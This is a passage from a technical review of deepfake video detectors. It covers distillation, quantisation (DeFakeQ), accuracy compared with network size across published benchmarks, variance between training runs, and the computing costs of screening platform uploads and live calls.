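Rana and Sung report that their detector beats all the others on FaceForensics++, Celeb-DF and a third dataset, VDFD. They rank detectors by F1 score, a kind of average of precision (the share of flagged videos that are fake) and recall (the share of fakes caught). An F1 score can't be higher than both, yet theirs is on all three datasets:

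| Dataset | Precision | Recall | Printed F1 | Recalculated F1 | Best other detector, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 99.79 | 99.81 | 99.94 | 99.80 | 99.82 |
| Celeb-DF | 99.61 | 99.39 | 99.96 | 99.50 | 99.65 |
| VDFD | 99.40 | 99.10 | 99.76 | 99.25 | 99.64 |

With the corrected scores, the detector doesn't lead on any of them. The differences are small. They might be larger on a dataset the detector hadn't trained on, but Rana and Sung don't report such a test.

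### Distillation

Rana and Sung describe their classifier as "distilled" from the image network Xception, but their training formula uses only the real and fake labels. In distillation, a student network also learns to match the scores of a teacher network. If a fake is labelled 1, the teacher gives it 0.7, and the two count equally, a student with one output does best by giving it a score of 0.85. The teacher's score adds the information that this fake is hard to recognise.

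In distillation, the student can be larger than its teacher. Heo, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfake Detection Scheme Based on Vision Transformer and Distillation*, used EfficientNet-B7 to teach a 24-layer transformer that also contained an EfficientNet-B7. They trained one of the student's outputs on the labels and another on the teacher's scores, weighted both equally, and used the output trained on the teacher's scores for testing.

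On 5,000 DFDC clips, the student's AUC was 97.8% and the teacher's 97.2%. The student missed 187 fakes and the teacher missed 335. But if half the clips were fake, the published F1 scores imply that the student raised about 220 false alarms, compared with about 115 for the teacher. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from the student labelling videos as fake more readily.

Other researchers do use distillation for compression. *A novel model compression method based on joint distillation* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) applies it to deepfake video detectors for devices with limited resources. *Multi-Layer Knowledge Distillation with Custom Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that a student with a quarter of its teacher's parameters is slightly more accurate than the teacher, at 97.23%. A smaller student with 1.25 million parameters, which would take up about 5 megabytes before any further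 compression, reaches 95.45%. These accuracies alone don't show how well the students detect unfamiliar fakes.

For video, the teacher can also learn from more frames than the student receives and pass on what it learned. *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence* (2020) describes video classification methods in which the student processes only a few frames but learns to produce features like the teacher's. Processing four frames instead of 32 would cut the backbone's computation to an eighth. In a medical example from *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a video network teaches an image network to find lesions in real time. A deepfake detector could learn in the same way which faults in a single frame tend to accompany unnatural motion, though it still couldn't measure flicker between frames it doesn't receive.

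STKD-VViT, a detector cited in *Teacher-Student Structure for Domain Adaptation in Ensemble Audio-Visual Video Deepfake Detection* (2026), applies spatio-temporal distillation to a video transformer to detect multimodal deepfakes, such as those that combine fake images and sound. *STIDNet* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also uses spatio-temporal distillation, but its detector needs a reference video of the person it protects, and a smaller network wouldn't remove that requirement.

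### How quantisation works

Distillation trains a new network. Quantisation keeps the existing one and stores its numbers with fewer bits. With k bits, each number becomes one of 2ᵏ integers:

integer = round(value / s) + z, limited to the range from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1

restored value = s × (integer − z)

The scale s is the distance between neighbouring levels, and z is the integer that represents zero. Suppose the levels must cover values from −0.5 to 1.0. Four bits give 16 levels, 0.1 apart, and eight bits give 256 levels, about 0.006 apart:

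| Original value | 4-bit integer | Restored | 8-bit integer | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 7 | 0.20 | 114 | 0.171 |
| 0.23 | 7 | 0.20 | 124 | 0.229 |
| 1.30 | 15 | 1.00 | 255 | 1.000 |

At four bits, 0.17 and 0.23 become the same number. 1.30 lies outside the range, so even eight bits can't preserve it. Widening the range would include it but move the levels further apart.

Storing each weight in eight bits instead of 32 cuts storage to a quarter, and using four bits cuts it to an eighth. Quantising the activations (the intermediate results of a pass) as well lets the processor use integer arithmetic, which is often faster. Post-training quantisation needs only a small sample of inputs, called a calibration set, to estimate the range of the activations.

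### DeFakeQ

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DEFAKEQ*, argue that deepfake detectors are unusually sensitive to rounding because they depend on faint traces, unevenly spread through the network. They applied three general-purpose quantisers (BRECQ, AdaLog and FIMA-Q) and their own method, DeFakeQ, to 11 networks trained on FaceForensics++. These are the results for ViT-Base, a standard image transformer, with bits per weight worked out from the file sizes:

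| Version | Storage (MB) | Bits per weight | AUC, DFD | AUC, Celeb-DF | AUC, DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 330.2 | 32 | 86.7 | 81.9 | 73.6 |
| BRECQ | 79.2 | 7.7 | 57.2 | 48.2 | 45.2 |
| AdaLog | 29.7 | 2.9 | 58.8 | 47.2 | 45.1 |
| FIMA-Q | 26.4 | 2.6 | 61.1 | 56.3 | 52.4 |
| DeFakeQ | 31.2 | 3.0 | 78.1 | 74.7 | 67.2 |

DeFakeQ differs from the others in how it distributes the bits and how it adjusts the quantised network.

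The method first scores each layer's importance by multiplying the size of every weight by the typical strength of its input channel, then averaging the products. A weight of 0.5 on a channel with strength 0.1 counts for 0.05, while a weight of 0.2 on a channel with strength 2 counts for 0.4. The method assumes that each extra bit halves a layer's rounding error, and it looks for the allocation with the lowest total of importance × 2⁻ᵇ, where b is the layer's number of bits. For two equally large layers with scores of 4 and 1 and an average budget of four bits, giving each layer four bits results in a total of 4/16 + 1/16 = 0.3125. Giving the more important layer five bits and the other three lowers the total to 4/32 + 1/8 = 0.25 with the same storage.

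DeFakeQ then adjusts the quantised network on 256 images so that its features stay close to the original detector's. For this step, it creates a second version of the quantised network in which a few randomly chosen channels return to full precision. Training pulls the features of both versions towards the original's for the same image and away from those for other images. The second version gradually gets more weight during training.

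On DFD, plain quantisation of ViT-Base gave an AUC of 54.9%. Distributing the bits by importance raised it to 62.4%, the feature adjustment alone raised it to 64.4%, and using both raised it to 78.1%. The complete method reached only 71.5% when it returned the same channels to full precision every time.

ViT-Base's score falls from 86.7% to 78.1%. Li and colleagues describe this as keeping about 90% of the original performance, but guessing scores 50%. The model's lead over guessing falls from 36.7 points to 28.1, so it keeps about 77% of that lead.

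The failure of the general quantisers is harder to interpret. *LightFakeDetect* cites typical losses of 2% to 4% at eight bits per weight, but BRECQ, which uses nearly eight, loses almost 30 points on DFD and does worse than FIMA-Q, which uses a third of the bits. Some AUCs are also well below the 50% expected from guessing, such as 36.1% for the small transformer DeiT-Small on DFDC. An AUC that low means the detector ranks real videos above fakes more often than not, while ordinary rounding noise should only push the AUC towards 50%.

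The comparison with distillation has a similar problem. The distilled network was only 31% smaller than the original, yet it scored between 35% and 50% on three datasets, although other teams have distilled working detectors. Heavy rounding may well be especially harmful to deepfake detection, but poorly tuned baselines could explain part of the gap. The results are stronger evidence that DeFakeQ can compress a detector than that general quantisers can't.

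Starting with a smaller network is another way to save storage. These are average AUCs over both versions of Celeb-DF, DFDC and its preview set:

| Network | Full precision (MB) | Average AUC | With DeFakeQ (MB) | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 330.2 | 79.9 | 31.2 | 72.7 |
| ViT-Small | 84.1 | 77.7 | 8.2 | 72.1 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 23.7 | 71.8 | 2.2 | 63.6 |

DeiT-Tiny at full precision takes less space than the quantised ViT-Base, and its accuracy is less than a point lower. Quantising ViT-Small gives about the same accuracy in a quarter of the space. Quantising DeiT-Tiny lowers its accuracy by more than eight points, perhaps because a network that small has less redundancy to offset the errors.

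All 11 networks score single frames, so the effect of heavy quantisation on a spatio-temporal detector is unknown. It could be worse for designs such as STIL, which subtract features in one frame from those in the next. If a feature rises from 0.17 to 0.23 between frames, the four-bit version in the example above rounds both values to 0.20, so subtracting them gives zero.

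## Whether fewer parameters mean lower accuracy

Quantising a detector usually makes it less accurate. It is harder to tell whether networks designed to be small are less accurate than large ones, because most papers compare detectors that also differ in training videos, face crops and pretraining. The original TALL paper, by Xu and colleagues, comes closest to a matched comparison of video detectors, listing results for many backbones trained on FaceForensics++ HQ and tested on Celeb-DF and DFDC.

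### The TALL comparison

These are the main rows, with AUCs in the last two columns. VTN is a transformer that encodes each frame separately and then compares the results.

| Network | ImageNet pretraining | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | Celeb-DF | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 1K | 19 | 8.3 | 78.19 | 66.81 |
| EfficientNet-B4, thumbnails | 1K | 19 | 8.3 | 83.37 | 67.15 |
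| ResNet-50 | 1K | 21 | 25.5 | 76.38 | 64.01 |
| ResNet-50, thumbnails | 1K | 21 | 25.5 | 80.90 | 65.54 |
| I3D | 1K | 25 | 222.7 | 78.24 | 65.58 |
| R3D-50 | 1K | 46 | 296.6 | 79.63 | 67.73 |
| VTN | 21K | 46 | 296.6 | 83.20 | 73.50 |
| ViT-B | 21K | 84 | 55.4 | 82.33 | 72.64 |
| ViT-B, thumbnails | 21K | 84 | 55.4 | 86.58 | 74.10 |
| Swin-B | 21K | 86 | 47.5 | 83.13 | 73.01 |
| Swin-B, thumbnails | 21K | 86 | 47.5 | 90.79 | 76.78 |
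| ViViT | 21K | 310 | 628 | 86.96 | 74.61 |

A network is on the accuracy-cost frontier if every other network that costs the same or less is also less accurate. Going by the published numbers, these networks are on it:

| Test set | Cost measured in parameters | Cost measured in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF | EfficientNet-B4, ViT-B and Swin-B, all with thumbnails | EfficientNet-B4 and Swin-B, both with thumbnails |
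| DFDC | The same three, plus VTN | The same two |

On Celeb-DF, EfficientNet-B4 with thumbnails is more accurate than I3D, R3D-50 and VTN, with fewer parameters than any of them and less than a twenty-fifth of the operations. On DFDC, VTN scores more than six points higher than EfficientNet-B4, which puts it on the frontier for parameters, meaning that no other model with as few parameters is as accurate. VTN is not on the frontier for operations, because Swin-B with thumbnails is more accurate and needs about a sixth as many. ViViT is never on the frontier, although it has by far the most parameters.

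### Two doubtful parameter counts

The table lists the same parameter and operation counts for VTN as for R3D-50, which looks like a copying error. *Video Transformer Network* (2021), which introduced VTN, reports 96 to 114 million parameters with a ViT-B backbone and 168 million with a ResNet-50. The table probably refers to the ViT-B version, since that is the one with ImageNet-21K pretraining. At that size, VTN is larger and less accurate than Swin-B with thumbnails, so it is no longer on the DFDC frontier.

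R3D-50 then takes VTN's place because it scores 0.58 points higher on DFDC than EfficientNet-B4 with thumbnails. A TALL++ version of EfficientNet-B4 would in turn replace R3D-50, since Xu and colleagues later reported 68.37% for the TALL++ version with 21 million parameters.

I3D's parameter count is also too high, because the colour network alone has about 12.3 million parameters. At that size, it is the smallest network in the table and therefore on the parameter frontier for both test sets. EfficientNet-B4 with thumbnails has about 7 million more parameters and scores 5.1 points higher on Celeb-DF and 1.6 points higher on DFDC.

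### Pretraining and copied scores

The transformers have the advantage of ImageNet-21K pretraining, and they are also larger. Each has at least 84 million parameters if VTN's count is corrected, while the convolutional networks have at most 46 million. On DFDC, the worst transformer beats the best convolutional network by 4.9 points, but the table can't show whether this is due to size, pretraining or the type of network.

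Among the convolutional models, size seems to matter much less. R3D-50 has more than twice as many parameters as EfficientNet-B4, but without thumbnails it scores only 1.4 points higher on Celeb-DF and 0.9 points higher on DFDC.

A study of still images gives some idea of how much pretraining can matter. In *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025) trained backbones on pictures from older AI generators and tested them on pictures from the next four generators to appear. Two of the backbones were ViT-L transformers of the same size, one pretrained with DINOv2, which uses pictures without captions, and the other with CLIP. With the standard training, the DINOv2 backbone scored 2.5 points higher. The gap was 0.9 points with milder changes to the training pictures, and 5.5 points when the networks trained on one altered copy of each picture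 instead of four.

If better pretraining raised the Celeb-DF score of EfficientNet-B4 with thumbnails by a little over three points, it would overtake ViT-B with thumbnails, which would then drop off the frontier. Matching Swin-B would take a gain of more than seven points on Celeb-DF and almost ten on DFDC. Pretraining could therefore explain part of the gap, but its effect on still images varied too much with the training method to estimate how much.

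Xu and colleagues ran most of these networks themselves but took VTN's scores from another paper, so VTN's training may have differed. The test videos may also differ, because the TALL paper lists FTCN's preview-set score under DFDC. If VTN's 73.50% comes from the preview set too, it is weak evidence of how VTN ranks against the other networks.

### What the operation counts measure

The counts in *Video Transformer Network* work out to about 4.2 billion operations per frame for ResNet-50 and 16.9 billion for ViT-B. Xu and colleagues list six times as many for ResNet-50 but 3.3 times as many for ViT-B, so dividing their column by one number won't correct it.

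The figures in the column also cover different amounts of video. I3D's count is consistent with a 64-frame clip, while a thumbnail covers four frames. The estimates below are for the same 32 frames of one video, or eight thumbnails or 32 separate pictures, and count each multiply-add as one operation. They use standard counts for each backbone and Gao and colleagues' count for I3D.

| Network | Listed operations (billions) | Estimate for 32 frames (billions) |
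|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4, thumbnails | 8.3 | 12 |
| ResNet-50, thumbnails | 25.5 | 34 |
| I3D | 222.7 | 56 |
| Swin-B, thumbnails | 47.5 | 130 |
| ViT-B, thumbnails | 55.4 | 135 |
| ResNet-50, single frames | 25.5 | 136 |
| Swin-B, single frames | 47.5 | 490 |
| VTN with ViT-B | 296.6 | 540 |

With this correction, I3D needs less than half as much computation as Swin-B with thumbnails, instead of nearly five times as much. EfficientNet-B4 and Swin-B with thumbnails are still the only networks in this table on the frontier, so the case for EfficientNet-B4 over I3D still holds. However, the corrected figures don't support the claim that 3D networks need more computation than a large transformer with thumbnails.

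Models can rank differently by running time than by parameters or operations. *Unveiling Deepfakes* (Shen, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) timed several backbones on an RTX 3090 graphics processor. EfficientNet-B7 took 21.1 milliseconds per picture and WideResNet-101 took 17.3, although EfficientNet-B7 has half as many parameters and needs less than half as many operations. EfficientNets rely on depthwise filters, which do little arithmetic for each number they fetch from memory. EfficientNet-B4's advantage is therefore probably smaller in milliseconds than in operations, much as SSTGNN's small parameter count brought only a modest gain in speed.

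### Three backbones with identical training settings

In *Beyond Frame-Level Accuracy*, Hasan, Hera and colleagues (2026) trained three image networks with the same face crops, data splits and settings. Each network scored single frames, and a video's score was the average of its frame scores. The training and test videos came from the same dataset.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Celeb-DF accuracy | Celeb-DF AUC | FaceForensics++ accuracy | FaceForensics++ AUC |
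|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 | 60.7 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 91.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 88.0 | 94.9 | 82.0 | 95.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.8 | 92.8 | 95.0 | 77.4 | 84.0 |

In Hasan and colleagues' results table, ResNet-18 has about an eighth of the parameters of the transformer ViT-B/16, yet it ties with ViT-B/16 on Celeb-DF by AUC and beats it by 11.5 points on FaceForensics++. Even EfficientNet-B0 beats ViT-B/16 on FaceForensics++. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that ViT-B/16 consistently outperforms the convolutional networks on both datasets.

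The transformer was pretrained only on ImageNet-1K here, which fits the suspicion that ImageNet-21K pretraining helped the transformers in the TALL comparison. The result is too uncertain to show much more. Hasan and colleagues trained each convolutional network once and the transformer three times, and they report two different AUCs on FaceForensics++ for one of the transformer runs, 84.2% in their main results and 99.0% elsewhere.

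Identical settings can also favour one network over another. Hasan and colleagues used a base learning rate (the size of each correction to the weights) of 0.000014 and reduced it further for earlier layers, which is common for transformers but low for a convolutional network such as EfficientNet-B0. In *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result*, lowering the learning rate of an EfficientNet-B0 backbone from 0.0002 to 0.00001 reduced AUC by 4.1 points in one run and by an average of 3.1 points in two more. The low learning rate, rather than the small number of parameters, may therefore explain EfficientNet-B0's poor Celeb-DF score.

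### Training settings can outweigh size

The same study shows how easily a difference in training can look like an effect of the network's design. The researchers compared plain EfficientNet-B0 with CAFRL, a larger network that adds frequency analysis to it, and with Xception. They trained all three on several levels of compression and tested them on FaceForensics++ LQ:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | AUC |
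|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 95.9 |
| CAFRL | 12.0 | 92.2 |
| Xception | 20.8 | 96.8 |

A 10.7-million-parameter version of CAFRL performed about as well as EfficientNet-B0, a network a third of its size, when both were trained with the same settings. Their average AUCs over three runs each were within 0.02 points of each other. CAFRL had appeared worse until researchers trained it with EfficientNet-B0's settings, which raised its AUC from 91.9% to 95.9%. The experiment could not detect differences smaller than about 1.5 to 1.7 points, so the extra parameters may still have had a small effect.

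Xception's lead over EfficientNet-B0 is also small, given that it has five times as many parameters. The lead fell from 0.9 to 0.4 points when Xception was trained with the same augmentation (random changes to the training pictures) as EfficientNet-B0. On Celeb-DF, which none of the networks was trained on, AUCs were only about 70%.

Pellegrini and colleagues saw training settings reverse a ranking. These are their average AUCs over three runs on pictures from unfamiliar generators:

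| Training | EfficientNet-B0 | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-L, CLIP | ViT-L, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one epoch | 88.8 | 85.1 | 92.1 | 94.6 |
| Standard, four epochs | 91.8 | 91.8 | 94.2 | 97.1 |
| Milder changes and repeated JPEG compression, one epoch | 90.2 | 92.8 | 94.8 | 95.6 |

After one standard epoch (one pass through the training set), EfficientNet-B0 is well ahead of the larger ResNet-50. After four they tie, and with the other augmentation ResNet-50 is ahead. The two ViT-L networks, with roughly 300 million parameters each, stay ahead of both throughout. Very large pretrained networks seem to have an advantage here, though the test used still images and the pretraining data differed.

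Using more computation on each picture didn't reliably help. Pellegrini and colleagues also scored five crops alongside the full picture, which took six times the computation. Adding the crops changed the AUC by less than 0.3 points for the ViT-L networks and lowered it by two to three points for the smaller ones.

### What averaging frame scores achieves

Averaging the scores of single frames is the simplest way to judge a video, and it adds no parameters. Hasan and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues report scores before and after averaging. These are means over three runs:

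| Detector | Trained on | Tested on | AUC, single frames | AUC, averaged over the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | FaceForensics++ | FaceForensics++ | 81.1 | 84.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Celeb-DF | Celeb-DF | 92.4 | 95.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF | 74.8 | 78.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | Celeb-DF | FaceForensics++ | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| VLAForge | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF | 91.1 | 96.5 |
| VLAForge | FaceForensics++ | DFDC | 87.2 | 89.6 |

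The gains from averaging range from about one to more than five points, as large as many that papers attribute to temporal modules. When a paper compares its video-level score with another detector's frame-level score, the difference may therefore come almost entirely from averaging. The TALL comparison avoids this problem because its single-frame networks already average their scores.

Averaging works because some errors, such as those from a blurred frame, differ from frame to frame and partly cancel. Other errors, such as those from unusual lighting, affect the whole video and remain. If σ² is the variance of the error in one frame's score and ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two frames, the average of n frames has a variance of:

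σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

With ρ = 0.5, the variance falls to 63% of its single-frame value with four frames, 56% with eight and 52% with 32, but never below 50%. For any ρ, four frames give three quarters of the possible reduction and eight give seven eighths. If real errors behave roughly like this, a small detector needs only a few well-spaced frames to get most of the reduction.

Hasan and colleagues also tried replacing the average with a GRU, a recurrent layer that processed the transformer's features for 16 frames in order. Its validation AUC was about 50%, which is chance level, compared with 82% for averaging. But they ran this test only once, and the features clearly contained useful evidence, so the problem was probably in how the GRU was trained. In *LightFakeDetect*, by contrast, a GRU raised the AUC on Celeb-DF by 3.5 points.

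### How much results vary between runs

Training the same network twice gives different scores because the program chooses some starting weights and the order of the examples at random. A number called the seed controls these choices. With three seeds, VLAForge scored between 95.9% and 97.0% on Celeb-DF. Hasan and colleagues' transformer, trained on FaceForensics++, scored between 77.5% and 79.7% on Celeb-DF.

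Some methods' results vary much more across random seeds than others'. In *Paired Geometric Supervision for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026), one configuration stayed between 94.0% and 94.3% on Celeb-DF-v2 over three seeds. Another, which used LoRA, had a standard deviation of 0.7 points on the same dataset and 2.1 points on a newer version of Celeb-DF.

Differences of less than about two points in the TALL comparison are therefore best treated as ties. By that standard, EfficientNet-B4 with thumbnails (83.37%), VTN (83.20%) and single-frame Swin-B (83.13%) tie on Celeb-DF. R3D-50 and EfficientNet-B4 with thumbnails tie on DFDC, where R3D-50 leads by 0.58 points. Swin-B with thumbnails leads EfficientNet-B4 with thumbnails by 7.4 points on Celeb-DF and 9.6 on DFDC, too much to attribute to chance variation between runs.

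Comparing sizes within one family of networks removes some of the differences other than size, but the results still conflict. At full precision, ViT-Small came within about two points of ViT-Base, while the spatio-temporal adapter lost about eight points on Celeb-DF with a smaller CLIP encoder. CAST did better on datasets it was not trained on with the smaller of its two backbones.

When the method stays fixed and the backbone changes, larger networks tend to be more accurate. In *Learning Real Facial Concepts for Independent Deepfake Detection* (2025), ViT-B had a higher average AUC on unfamiliar datasets than EfficientNet or Xception. Shen and colleagues' detector, which runs three Xception networks in parallel, scored 87.2% for single frames on Celeb-DF, compared with 81.3% for one Xception. It has 4.6 times as many parameters and takes 3.5 times as long to run. Some of the gain comes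 from frequency information and extra training objectives rather than size.

For fully generated video, *Seeing What Matters* (2025) compares backbones trained the same way. DINOv2, an image network, outperformed Hiera, a network that models space and time together. The AUCs were close to 100%, which left little room for the networks to differ.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test of size would compare several sizes of one network, such as EfficientNet-B0 to B7 or ViT-Tiny to ViT-Large, all pretrained on the same data. Each would train on the same real and fake videos, with the same face crops and frames. The learning rate and training length should be tuned separately for each network, with the same number of tuning attempts, on validation videos excluded from the final test.

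The researchers would report all stored parameters, including frozen ones, and measure operations, memory and time for a whole video on a named device. They would also need enough training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, a standard calculation gives the number of runs needed per network for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points:

runs ≈ 15.7 / d²

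Detecting a two-point difference in accuracy takes about four runs of each network, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 16. Most of the papers discussed here report only one run.

Every detector that compares frames should also be tested against a single-frame network that uses the same amount of computation. Averaging EfficientNet-B0's scores over 32 frames takes about 12 billion multiply-adds, roughly the same as running EfficientNet-B4 on eight thumbnails. Comparing those two would show whether limited computation is better used to compare frames or to view each one at full size.

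## What it costs to run detectors on phones and platforms

The main constraint on a detector depends on where it runs. A platform that scans every upload needs high throughput, measured in videos checked per second, but can often wait minutes for a result. A detector for live video calls needs low latency, because a warning is little use after a scam victim has sent the money. An app that checks saved videos on a phone has to fit in the phone's storage and memory without draining the battery, but its user can wait a few seconds.

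### Scanning ten million videos a day

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a platform receives ten million videos a day and scores eight clips from each. That is about 926 clips a second. The operation counts that Xu and colleagues list for one clip give these totals:

| Network | Operations per clip | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| TALL-Swin | 47.5 billion | 44 trillion |
| R3D-50 | 296.6 billion | 275 trillion |

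One data-centre processor can do a large part of this work. *TwinD* (2026) presents a detector that scores about 1,000 frames a second on an A100, a graphics processor from 2020, in batches of 128 frames of 224 × 224 pixels. It takes input in the same format as an image transformer about as large as CLIP's large encoder. A network of that size needs roughly 80 billion multiply-adds per frame, so the A100 sustains about 80 trillion a second. At that rate, TALL-Swin would need about half an A100 and R3D-50 about three and a half, although 3D convolutions often use the hardware less efficiently. Nvidia rates the H100, the A100's successor, at about three times the speed.

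TwinD itself would need four A100s to score 32 frames from every video. A real platform would need more to handle peak upload hours, but even twelve would be a small cluster.

Electricity use is also modest. *Scalable, Energy-Efficient Optical-Neural Architecture for Multiplexed Deepfake Video Detection* (Kashani, Chen and Ozcan, 2026) assumes that an RTX 4090 graphics card uses 5.5 trillionths of a joule per operation, which works out to about 240 watts for TALL-Swin and 1.5 kilowatts for R3D-50. Actual use would be higher, because the assumed figure matches the card's rated power divided by its peak speed.

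### Is the network the bottleneck?

If the videos last ten seconds, the platform must decode about 35,000 frames a second, although the detector scores only 3,700 of them. One-minute videos require six times as much decoding, but the detector's computation stays the same.

Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) note in *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* that a platform usually decodes uploads anyway to make copies in different sizes. A detector built into that process adds little decoding work, while a separate service that receives compressed files has to do all the decoding itself.

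Published timings seldom separate decoding from face detection. *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (2025) does give a time for preprocessing, which includes aligning the faces. On a T4, a small server graphics card, a ten-second clip took about 2.2 seconds in total, of which preprocessing took 0.42 seconds. The paper gives the speed as about 120 frames a second, counting all 250 frames in the original clip. The pipeline received only eight frames per second of video, so it processed about 37 frames a second.

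At 0.42 seconds per video, preprocessing alone would occupy about 49 T4s in the platform example. TwinD's network needs about 0.03 seconds for 32 frames on an A100, which is faster than a T4. If those two steps ran one after the other, eliminating the network's time would shorten the total by only 7%. In the T4 pipeline, however, the steps after preprocessing take four fifths of the time, so a network that needs less compute could save much more time.

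Many reported speeds leave out the earlier steps:

- *DeepFake Detection Based on the Discrepancy Between the Face and its Context* (2020) reports 90.6 frames a second without face detection. The authors had not optimised their face detector for speed, and suggest replacing it with face tracking.
- *Stop My Dancing! Understanding, Detecting and Attributing Motion-Aware Deepfake Videos* (2026) presents MoDA, a detector for videos that animate a person's whole body. Its "end-to-end" time of 0.183 seconds for 24 frames is exactly the sum of four modules inside the network.
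- *Cross-Branch Orthogonality for Improved Generalization in Face Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that Xception classifies 100 videos in 0.82 seconds on an A100, including preprocessing. If each video had 300 frames, that would mean decoding more than 36,000 frames a second, so the timing probably starts from frames already extracted.

For a platform that samples a few dozen frames per video, a well-batched network is unlikely to be the main expense. The network becomes the bottleneck again if the detector is a large vision-language model, which processes both images and text. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested one that took 16 seconds per clip. At that speed, checking one clip from each of the ten million videos would keep about 1,850 processors busy.

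### Screening in stages

In 2020, Kukanov, Karttunen and colleagues argued in *Cost Sensitive Optimization of Deepfake Detector* that platforms should treat deepfake detection as screening, because only a small fraction of uploads are fake. One way to screen cheaply is to run a small model on everything and pass doubtful videos to a larger one. The average cost per video is:

average cost = D + C₁ + q × C₂

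D is the cost of decoding and face detection, C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the small and large models, and q is the share of videos passed on. The large model never receives a fake that the small one has cleared, so:

share of fakes lost at the first stage = 1 − r₁

share of fakes caught overall = r₁ × r₂

Here r₁ is the share of fakes that the small model passes to the large model, and r₂ is the share of those that the large model catches.

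Suppose the first stage is EfficientNet-B4 with thumbnails, at about 12 billion multiply-adds per video, and the second is Swin-B with thumbnails, at about 130 billion. If the first stage passes on 10% of videos, the average is 12 + 0.1 × 130 = 25 billion, about a fifth of the compute needed to run Swin-B on everything. Now suppose that 10,000 uploads a day, or one in a thousand, are fake, and that the first stage passes on 90% of fakes and the second catches 95% of those. The platform then misses 1,000 fakes a day at the first stage and 450 at the second. Lowering the first stage's threshold would reduce its misses but send more real videos to Swin-B. Staging doesn't change D, so it saves little if decoding and face detection take more compute than the networks.

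Cakiroglu and colleagues tried to design a first stage that needs almost no computation. It scores the motion vectors already stored in compressed video, which record how blocks of the picture move between frames. This takes about 100,000 multiply-adds per 16 frames, compared with 18 billion for the image model in their second stage. Their current software still decodes the frames to get the vectors, though a purpose-built reader could avoid that.

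They tested the system on fully generated video:

| Share of clips passed on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 15% | 78% |
| 89% | 69% |
| Image model on every clip | 76% |

Sending 15% of clips to the second stage, an image model, took a seventh of the computation of running that model on every clip, and was slightly more accurate. Sending more clips lowered accuracy because the image model often misclassified clips that the first stage had classified correctly. A second model therefore has to be more accurate than the first on the clips it receives, which its overall accuracy doesn't guarantee.

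With the vision-language model as the second stage, accuracy on a smaller balanced test rose from 63% to 72% when the first stage passed on 24% of clips. It had to pass on 55% to get close to the model's own 80%, so a weak first stage limits how much staging can save.

### Live calls

In a live call, a detector's delay is the time it takes to collect the frames plus the time it takes to process them. At 30 frames a second, a four-frame clip takes about a tenth of a second to arrive and a 32-frame clip about a second. A detector that needs frames spread over ten seconds takes at least that long to give its first result, however fast it processes them.

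High throughput doesn't guarantee low latency. A single video call would take more than four seconds to supply the 128 frames in a TwinD batch. A server could fill the batch sooner by combining frames from many calls, but a detector on the user's device would have to use smaller, less efficient batches.

Timing one step in isolation can also mislead. *Leveraging Simultaneous Usage of Edge GPU Hardware Engines for Video Face Detection* (2025) describes a face recognition pipeline on Nvidia's Orin, a processor for small devices. The measured decoding delay rose when face recognition slowed down, although the decoder was no slower. The delay also varied between frames because the decoder reconstructs some frames using others. The pipeline was fastest with face detection on a separate accelerator and recognition on the graphics processor.

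A detector that runs throughout a video call has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it gives one verdict a second and wrongly flags a real face 0.1% of the time, a half-hour call has an 83% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. In practice errors cluster, so the chance would be lower, but it still rises with the length of the call.

Cakiroglu and colleagues keep the highest score so far in a video and compare it with a fixed threshold. They choose the threshold so that no more than 5% of real videos exceed it at any point. In their main test, 3.9% of real videos exceeded it, but on another dataset 6.8% did, so the threshold needs resetting when the kind of video changes.

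*Shaking the Fake* (2024) presents SFake, a detection method for phones that uses a physical test instead of a large network. It makes the phone vibrate during the call and checks whether the face in the video shows the expected disturbance, which face-swapping software may fail to reproduce. Accuracy was above 95% for all the forging methods tested. The slowest step is measuring changes in brightness around selected areas, frame by frame. SFake can't check video that has already been recorded, because it has to disturb the camera during filming.

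### Two detectors built for speed

*A Spatial-Frequency Aware Multi-Scale Fusion Network for Real-Time Deepfake Detection* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SFMFNet, which scores single images. The network separates coarse from fine patterns to find suspicious regions, then shrinks the feature maps before applying attention, which leaves fewer tokens to compare. It has 6.64 million parameters and needs 1.27 billion operations for a 256 × 256 image. Trained on FaceForensics++, it reached an AUC of 81.1% on Celeb-DF and 73.1% on DFDC. Xception, which needs almost five times as many operations, reached 73.7% and 70.8% in the same comparison.

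Lv and colleagues use "real-time" in their title but report no latency or frame rate, and they ran their experiments on V100 server processors. The network's low operation count makes real-time use plausible but, as with EfficientNet-B7, doesn't show how fast it runs.

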